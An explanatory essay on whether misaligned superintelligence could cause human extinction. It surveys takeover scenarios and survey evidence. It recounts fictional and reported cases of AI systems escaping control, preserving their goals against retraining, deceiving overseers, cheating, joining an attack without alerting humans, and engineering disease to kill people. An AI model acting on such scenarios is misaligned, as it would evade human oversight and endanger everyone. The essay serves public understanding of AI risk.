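It doesn't show how much faster the work is going. In its risk report that August, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A month earlier, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that individual Anthropic researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, since they were merging eight times as much code a day as before. Both could be right if shortages of computing power and slow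 experiments limit the company's overall research speed.

METR also found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the speedup, but had no decisive evidence. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and AI agents weren't good enough then to have caused that. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later.

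In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a logarithmic scale, the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If AI caused this acceleration, the acceleration is evidence for the first premise. It would also bear on the fourth premise, that the machine could defeat humanity, because a company that speeds up this much could soon get far ahead of its rivals.

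There are more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, and that its president described a model from around the turning point as the result of two years of research. The measure also leaves out a lot. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same prediction error but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

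Two such indices show no sudden break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of ability had accelerated, but nobody has shown that the acceleration is runaway. Straight lines that became steeper at some point fitted the data better than a hyperbolic curve, which Epoch also tried.

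Computing power is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth also supports the first premise, since more chips allow larger models and more experiments. But an explosion that took only days would have to come almost entirely from better software, because chip production could not respond in time. The fourth premise depends partly on who owns the chips, since a machine whose makers have only a fraction of them would find it harder to outgrow everyone else.

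None of these figures measures what goals the machines would have. The second premise, that their goals may be wrong, could become more plausible if models trained their successors without human checks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could then compound until people lose control. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" given how uncertain alignment still is.

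### Would many misaligned systems be safer than one?

If progress is gradual, several superintelligences of similar strength may appear at about the same time. Suppose three companies each build one, and each machine has an even chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one machine is well aligned, and the same chance that at least one is misaligned. Adding more machines raises both probabilities. This makes people safer if a well-aligned machine can protect them from a misaligned one of equal strength, but puts them in more danger if attack is easier than defence.

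The chances would probably not be independent, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same mistake could affect all of them. A million copies of one model may amount to a single competitor if they share the same goals.

If every machine were misaligned in a different way, each would have reasons to stop the others from taking over. One might expose another's plans to people. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Some of Google DeepMind's agents objected to the others' cheating, but none of the agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human.

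Rivals can also make deals. Empires have often divided up territory without asking the people who lived there, and misaligned machines might do the same with the Earth. If they fought instead, they could kill us by accident. Hanson is more hopeful because he expects machines to rely on property law when dealing with one another, which would give them a reason to keep it. This would protect people only as long as the machines could not easily replace it with a law that excluded us.

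Several misaligned superintelligences would probably be somewhat safer than one at first, mainly because people would have more time to notice the problem and more chances to play the machines against each other. But unless at least one of them cared about people, humanity might still gradually lose control.

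## By what routes could a misaligned superintelligence kill everyone?

The last two premises of the extinction argument are that a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity and that humans would not survive its victory. They need separate evidence because conquerors rarely kill everyone they conquer. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Existential Risk Observatory uses this example in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) to argue that a takeover may require killing only about one person in 8,000.

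Extinction therefore needs some further cause. The published scenarios suggest four.

| Why people die | Example | Relation to takeover |
|---|---|---|
| They are in the way | A machine kills people who might switch it off or build a rival | During the takeover or after it |
| The machine uses what they live on | Factories and power stations replace farmland | After the takeover |
| War | Governments fight because AI systems misled them | Possible without any takeover |
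| They lose the means of life | Machines outbid people for land and energy | After a slow loss of control |

A machine has to intend people's deaths only when they are in its way. The other causes could wipe out humanity even if no human or machine had that goal.

### Three stories of a fast takeover

Yudkowsky gave an early and much-discussed scenario in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so it does a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. Human workers would be too slow for it, so it would look for a faster way to act on the world. In his example it uses advanced nanotechnology, molecule-sized machines that can build things, including more machines. People carry out the first physical steps without knowing what they are helping with, and after that the AI no longer needs human help.

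This scenario assumes that such machines are physically possible, that an AI could design them with very few experiments, and that nobody would notice in time. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI begins by working out how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and no self-copying molecular factories followed. But designing such a factory requires much more than predicting a protein's shape, so their absence is little evidence about whether a superintelligence could do the rest.

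Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story in which extinction takes longer. A company leaves its new model, Sable, running on an enormous number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable works out how to keep its goals through further training, copies itself out of the company, and gets money to rent computers and pay people. It still needs human society, so killing everyone would defeat its own plans. Instead it arranges an epidemic that kills many people. The survivors, desperate for cures, give AI systems more computers and robots. They die later, when Sable has become far more intelligent and uses up the planet for its own purposes.

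Sable's plan works only if its developers fail to notice it, no other AI exposes it, and frightened governments rely more on AI instead of shutting AI down. Some of this is easier to believe after 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face and none of them alerted a human. But those agents were trying to pass an exercise, and they left an extensive written record of their actions.

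*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over its research, and one of them develops goals of its own. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down, returns to a design that people can monitor, and keeps control. In the other, it keeps racing a Chinese rival. Its AI builds a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal, and both governments let them run factories and armed forces. For a while people are rich and mostly content. In 2030, once robots can do all the necessary work, the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered disease because people are in the way of its expansion.

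By then the AI has already taken over, and people have been living under its control without realising it. The delay makes sense because an AI that depends on human electricians needs to keep them alive. The second ending therefore requires the AI to pass as trustworthy for years and robots to be built extraordinarily fast.

A misaligned superintelligence would have the most reason to kill people for being in its way while they could still switch it off, attack its data centres or build a rival. Once firmly in control, it could use gentler methods, such as stopping people from making advanced chips and watching them closely enough to prevent a new AI project, though killing them might still be simpler than guarding them forever.

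### Death as a side effect

People have driven many species extinct without disliking them, often by clearing the forests they lived in. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to treat us much the same way. In the 2008 chapter he wrote that the AI would feel neither hatred nor affection for people, who are simply "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Human bodies are a poor source of atoms compared with the rest of the planet, so people would probably die before the machine used their atoms, when it changed the conditions they need to live.

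A superintelligence could kill everyone with waste heat from its industry, without using a weapon and perhaps without considering people at all. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose a machine economy runs on nuclear fusion and doubles its energy use every year, starting from today's human total. After six years, its waste heat would equal about 1% of the absorbed sunlight and warm the planet by less than one degree Celsius. After ten years, it would equal about 17%, and the simplest physical estimate gives a warming of roughly 11 degrees. After twelve years, the warming would reach nearly 40 degrees and kill almost everything alive.

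The example assumes that the machine already controls the world, since people would otherwise try to stop it long before year twelve. It also assumes that the machine's goal rewards unlimited growth, and that it would rather grow on Earth than move its industry into space. A machine that put even a modest value on keeping people alive could avoid this outcome by building in space, which is why it matters so much whether it would spare us.

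### War

AI could also contribute to a war between human governments. A faulty system might report an attack that isn't happening, or a government might strike first because it fears a rival is about to build a superintelligence. A misaligned AI could deceive leaders to set its opponents against each other. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, identified possible ways AI could lead to war but thought such a war unlikely.

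Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so war alone is unlikely to explain extinction. It is more likely to help a superintelligence take over, because governments at war might hand over decisions they would normally keep, and the survivors would be less able to resist. But a machine that depends on human power stations and chip factories would have good reason to avoid a war that destroyed them.

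A war between superintelligences could be worse than one between humans because they might have weapons that don't exist yet and no interest in protecting civilians. Such a war could cause human extinction by accident, without either side first winning control of the world.

### Losing the means of life

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two alternatives to the familiar picture of a single machine that surprises everyone and seizes power, which Christiano thought was probably wrong.

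One route is a slow failure, "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is best at pursuing things that people can measure, so society gets more of those and less of what people actually want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes and succeed by making crimes harder to report. Each system seems to work, but over time people lose the ability to understand what is going wrong or to change it.

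The other story ends "with a bang". Training produces some systems that try to increase their influence, because influence helps them score well. They behave well as long as doing so is useful to them. During a crisis, perhaps a war or a natural disaster, many of them stop cooperating at once, and people can't regain control. In both stories people lose control permanently, but they don't necessarily all die.

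People might not be able to switch the systems off when things started to go badly. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the systems to 100 billion employees. Once they do nearly all the world's work, people have no other way to get it done, and the employees can stop anyone from dismissing them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also drops the assumption that the AI seeks power. It argues that the present economy serves people because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep them healthy and educated. Culture also depends on people, since an ideology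 that kills all its followers has nobody left to spread it.

If machines can do all this better and more cheaply, those reasons disappear, even if no machine plans it. Firms that insist on human managers lose business to firms that don't. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less need to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so voters may find it harder to restrain them when they most need to.

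Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose almost all influence over where the world is going, though they may live comfortably on dividends or government payments. In absolute disempowerment, the only kind that leads to extinction, people can no longer meet their basic needs, because machines compete with them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them.

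People who live comfortably could starve if an essential resource is fixed in quantity. Suppose total spending grows 1,000-fold while human incomes grow tenfold, and the price of land rises in line with total spending. People could buy ten times as many manufactured goods if their prices stayed the same, but could rent only 1% as much land as before. They would starve unless somebody found a way to grow food on far less land.

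People would not starve if they owned the land, because the rise in its price would make them rich, and they could refuse to sell. The last step to extinction therefore requires people to lose their property, or a few people to own nearly all of it and abandon everyone else. People could lose their property if courts and police no longer depended on human support. Abandonment by a few owners could kill most of humanity, but the owners would survive.

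Ordinary policy could address some of the danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that managing this risk would largely mean controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because the governments that would have to do this are themselves changing. They don't think anyone has a concrete and plausible plan.

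*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a large assumption, because billions of people who saw their livelihoods disappearing would riot, vote, strike and sabotage data centres while they still could, and AI companies need political calm to build. A slow decline gives people many chances to resist, though there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that resistance is necessary.

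### How hard is it to kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is one of the few detailed attempts to work out how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by asking whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone could succeed using nuclear weapons, engineered disease or changes to the climate. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

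The researchers concluded that exploding all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland, and the explosions would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was more dangerous, but extinction requires killing almost everyone. An illness that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer's team thought a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. Leaving only 5,000 survivors would require a death rate of about 99.99994%. The researchers thought engineered disease could come close to this in principle, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.

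Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, perhaps near the poles. However, industry can produce greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The study therefore found two threats that might cause extinction, both extremely difficult to carry out, which partly contradicted the team's hypothesis.

According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed:

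- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to finish the job after society collapsed

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

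The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to three methods already known to humans. This is fair but hard to test, and one reader replied that critics of RAND's study ought to offer a concrete alternative. The Observatory's better objection is that RAND imagined an AI attacking a world that people still run. If the AI takes over first, it can pursue extinction by any method and at any speed.

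RAND's list is less demanding for an AI that already rules the world. Such an AI has the physical systems and no longer needs to hide, so it still needs only the objective and the ability to manage without people. In the waste heat example, it doesn't need the objective either. RAND shows that killing everyone directly, as a way of winning, would be extremely difficult, but it offers much less reassurance about the decades after a human defeat.

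### What AI systems can do so far

The evidence on AI's ability to take control of computer systems has changed quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger security and no weaknesses planted for a model to find. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help.

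| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. They also faced no human defenders, who in a real attack can use AI too.

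This is strong evidence that an AI could get into many computer networks, but much weaker evidence that it could operate the equipment connected to them. A power station, for example, has operators, manual controls and people who will drive out to see what is wrong. But for a takeover, access to computers may matter more than access to power stations, because an AI can use that access to get money, copy itself and read its opponents' messages.

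Biology is harder to judge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, which both spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

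The people with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the odds of completing them. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

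The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025, even for people advised by models that did well on written biology tests. This is relevant to misuse by amateurs, but it has little bearing on a superintelligence, which wouldn't have to rely on beginners if it could pay trained scientists or control capable robots. The models are also more than a year old.

Running without people looks like the most distant item on RAND's list. Current AI systems depend on human workers for electricity, chips, spare parts and repairs. An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would soon stop running, so one that aimed to keep running would have to wait until it no longer needed those workers.

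### Would a victorious AI let people live?

Researchers disagree about how likely a misaligned AI would be to kill everyone once it had taken over and no longer needed humans. MIRI calls human extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Others who take the danger of a takeover seriously are less sure. Christiano's estimates in *My views on "doom"* (2023) imply that most people would die in only about half of AI takeovers.

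In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separates three reasons an AI might kill people: to make its takeover easier, as a side effect of industrial growth, or because killing them is itself one of its goals. He and Christiano argue that side effects are less certain to kill everyone than they seem, because keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving us our share.

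An AI would need very little concern for people to spare us. Suppose it gives weight *w* to our survival and 1 − *w* to its main goal, and sparing us would use up a share *c* of its resources. It does better by sparing us if *w* is greater than (1 − *w*)*c*, which is roughly *c* when both numbers are small. If it would have to give up only the Earth's sunlight, a weight of one part in two billion is enough. That much concern doesn't seem far-fetched for a model trained on human writing.

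How much the AI would lose by leaving the Earth habitable depends heavily on how patient it is. At first it has only the Earth to work with, so sparing the planet might delay its spread into space. If it values all future years equally, a year's delay loses it about one part in several billion of what it could otherwise gain, roughly the share of reachable galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of range each year. If it values each year 1% less than the year before, the same delay loses it about 1%, and it would need tens of millions of times as much concern for us to spare us as the patient AI would.

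Soares replied in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a superintelligence wouldn't spare humanity just because doing so took few resources, unless it wanted to at least a little. Yudkowsky later illustrated this with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The sunlight that reaches Earth is the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of that fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because you ask. Soares added that people might also threaten the AI, since they have already built one superintelligence and could build another.

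In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he argued that even slight concern for people is less likely than it sounds. Humans' concern for weaker creatures comes from the particular way humans evolved, and other minds need not share it. A machine might instead care about something that only resembles our welfare, much as people who were fond of wolves bred them into pugs. *AI 2027* has a similar outcome, in which the AI has some interest in humanity but saves nobody. It stores scans of dead people's brains and later breeds contented creatures that resemble humans.

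Both sides are guessing about the values of a mind that doesn't exist. Language models give some support to Greenblatt's view, since their values seem closer to ours than a paperclip maximiser's. But Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm and still carried on with its exercise, so a model can have some concern for people and give it too little weight.

A superintelligence might also spare us in order to trade with us. Katja Grace, in *We don't trade with ants* (2023), points out that people would probably hire ants to clean pipes or find leaks if ants could understand the offer. We can talk to an AI, so it might hire us. That would keep people alive only as long as their work was worth more than the resources they used. Most farmers stopped keeping horses after the invention of the tractor, even though horses could still pull carts.

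A stranger proposal is that an AI might spare people even if they were of no use to it. Some other civilisation might have built its AI safely and might care about less fortunate ones. It could run simulations in which a newly victorious AI seems to control the world, and reward the AIs that spare their people. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare us as a precaution, since doing so would take few of its resources. Soares objects that our survival would then depend on another civilisation's success and generosity, because a civilisation that has already lost has nothing of its own to offer. He also allows that an AI might keep records of human minds to sell to aliens, which most people wouldn't regard as survival.

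Sparing people would take few of the AI's resources, but this matters most once it has won. During a close fight it could lose everything by holding back, so even an AI willing to leave us the Earth might kill billions of people to get control of it.

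## How likely is this, and is it the largest risk?

Published guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from near 0 to near 100%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Many of these figures include takeovers that leave people alive, so the chance of extinction alone must be lower. Whether AI is the largest extinction risk is a separate question, because the risk from AI could be small and still be larger than any other.

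### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calculated the risk by splitting the argument into six steps. He estimated how likely each step was by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, act on their plans and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
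| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Humanity permanently loses nearly all its power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Progress in 2026 mostly affects the first two steps of his argument. If both are now certain, multiplying the probabilities of the other four gives about 10%. That figure still includes outcomes other than extinction. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to extinction, which would put the probability of extinction at about 2.5%.

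Splitting an argument into steps shows where two people disagree, but multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a low result. Someone who writes 80% for each step to avoid sounding too sure, when the evidence supports 95%, ends up with 26% after six steps instead of 74%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It can just as easily inflate the estimated risk, since listing six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and giving each of them 80%, produces a 74% chance of disaster.

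Multiplying the chances of each step also gives the wrong answer if people forget that the steps are connected. Suppose you think two pictures of the world are equally likely. In one, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and in the other each has a 30% chance. Each step has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying six of those together gives about 5%. The correct chance that all six happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, about 27%. If the early steps happen, you are probably in the more dangerous world, so the later steps become more likely too.

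A chain of conditional probabilities also covers only one route to catastrophe, which in Carlsmith's case is AI that seeks power. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to seek power, so its probability would have to be added to his estimate.

Most surveys ask for one overall number, which avoids these mistakes but makes others harder to catch. If someone just says 5%, nobody can tell which step they doubt, or whether they would have said 0.5% on another day.

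### Polls from before ChatGPT

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

The best-known early figures come from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100 in an informal questionnaire, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

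| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from any cause was 19%. AI tied as the most likely cause, although respondents thought nearly every other risk in the table was more likely to kill a million people. They seem to have believed that a superintelligence capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a pandemic would not.

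Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents had never seen a modern language model, and they rated nanotechnology weapons as highly as AI.

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they approached replied. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to say how likely each of five outcomes for humanity would be. On average, respondents gave a probability of 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

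That average combines groups that gave very different answers. The mean was 24% among people at two conferences on AGI, 18% among those at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the 29 who replied out of a hundred of the most cited AI researchers, and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The more worried groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom helped to run, and they were much more likely to reply. A few very high answers can pull up a mean, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2008 medians.

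The last big forecasting exercise before ChatGPT was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI and biological weapons, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For AI alone, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

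Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions, so their disagreement did not simply come from different expectations about the next few years.

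The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Superforecasters may also rely too much on the assumption that the future usually resembles the present, which works well for forecasts over two years but could fail badly over eighty.

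The institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate by mid-2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress. So their record gives no reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100. But their underestimates of AI progress suggest that both groups' AI estimates were too low, at least where they assumed powerful AI was far away.

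Even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the matter. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity were extinct, and survival would favour the superforecasters only slightly, because they gave it a 99% chance and the specialists gave it 94%.

### What thousands of AI researchers think

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The group randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

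| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Mentioning a specific danger probably made it easier to imagine.

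Respondents to the same survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047 but, strangely, put the date for every *occupation* at 2116. They also thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Alpöge produced a computer-checked proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, only three years after the survey.

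Critics also dislike how the survey frames its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that some questions require people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. One question, about whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity, does require that assumption, but the three questions in the table don't, and they got similar answers.

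Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it contains no explanation of how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to the group's funding from effective altruists.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered many of these complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Only 15% of the researchers she contacted took part, so the sample could still be biased. But the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from a few people who were already very worried.

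A more serious problem is that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. In a separate study linked to the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in *X*". Grace replies that an AI researcher who really believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether a sincere estimate of 5% is well founded.

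She also concedes that the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of AI *wiping out* humanity therefore overstate the survey's findings.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked researchers about their worries rather than for probabilities. Conducted in June and July 2024, it drew 4,260 responses from people who had recently published AI papers, including 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). When asked about AI overall, 87% thought its benefits at least balanced its risks.

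O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. They criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, which hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace responds that O'Donovan's survey had a weaker method, since only about 4% of the people invited ended up in the results.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 3.4% also covers only one of several related categories. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI and 1% disempowerment. Together these make roughly 10%, or somewhat less because an answer could fall into several categories. That would put these worries combined about level with malicious use.

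Field ran a smaller survey of 111 people, with a response rate of 10%, to find out why experts disagree. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. Opinions fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool without goals that people could always switch off, and others as an agent that would develop its own drives.

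The least worried were also the least familiar with the arguments. In the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their ideas better. But people who find an idea silly also tend not to read about it, so their scepticism may cause their unfamiliarity as much as result from it.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

None of these surveys measured what researchers think after the events of 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers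 were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026), though a takeover need not mean extinction.

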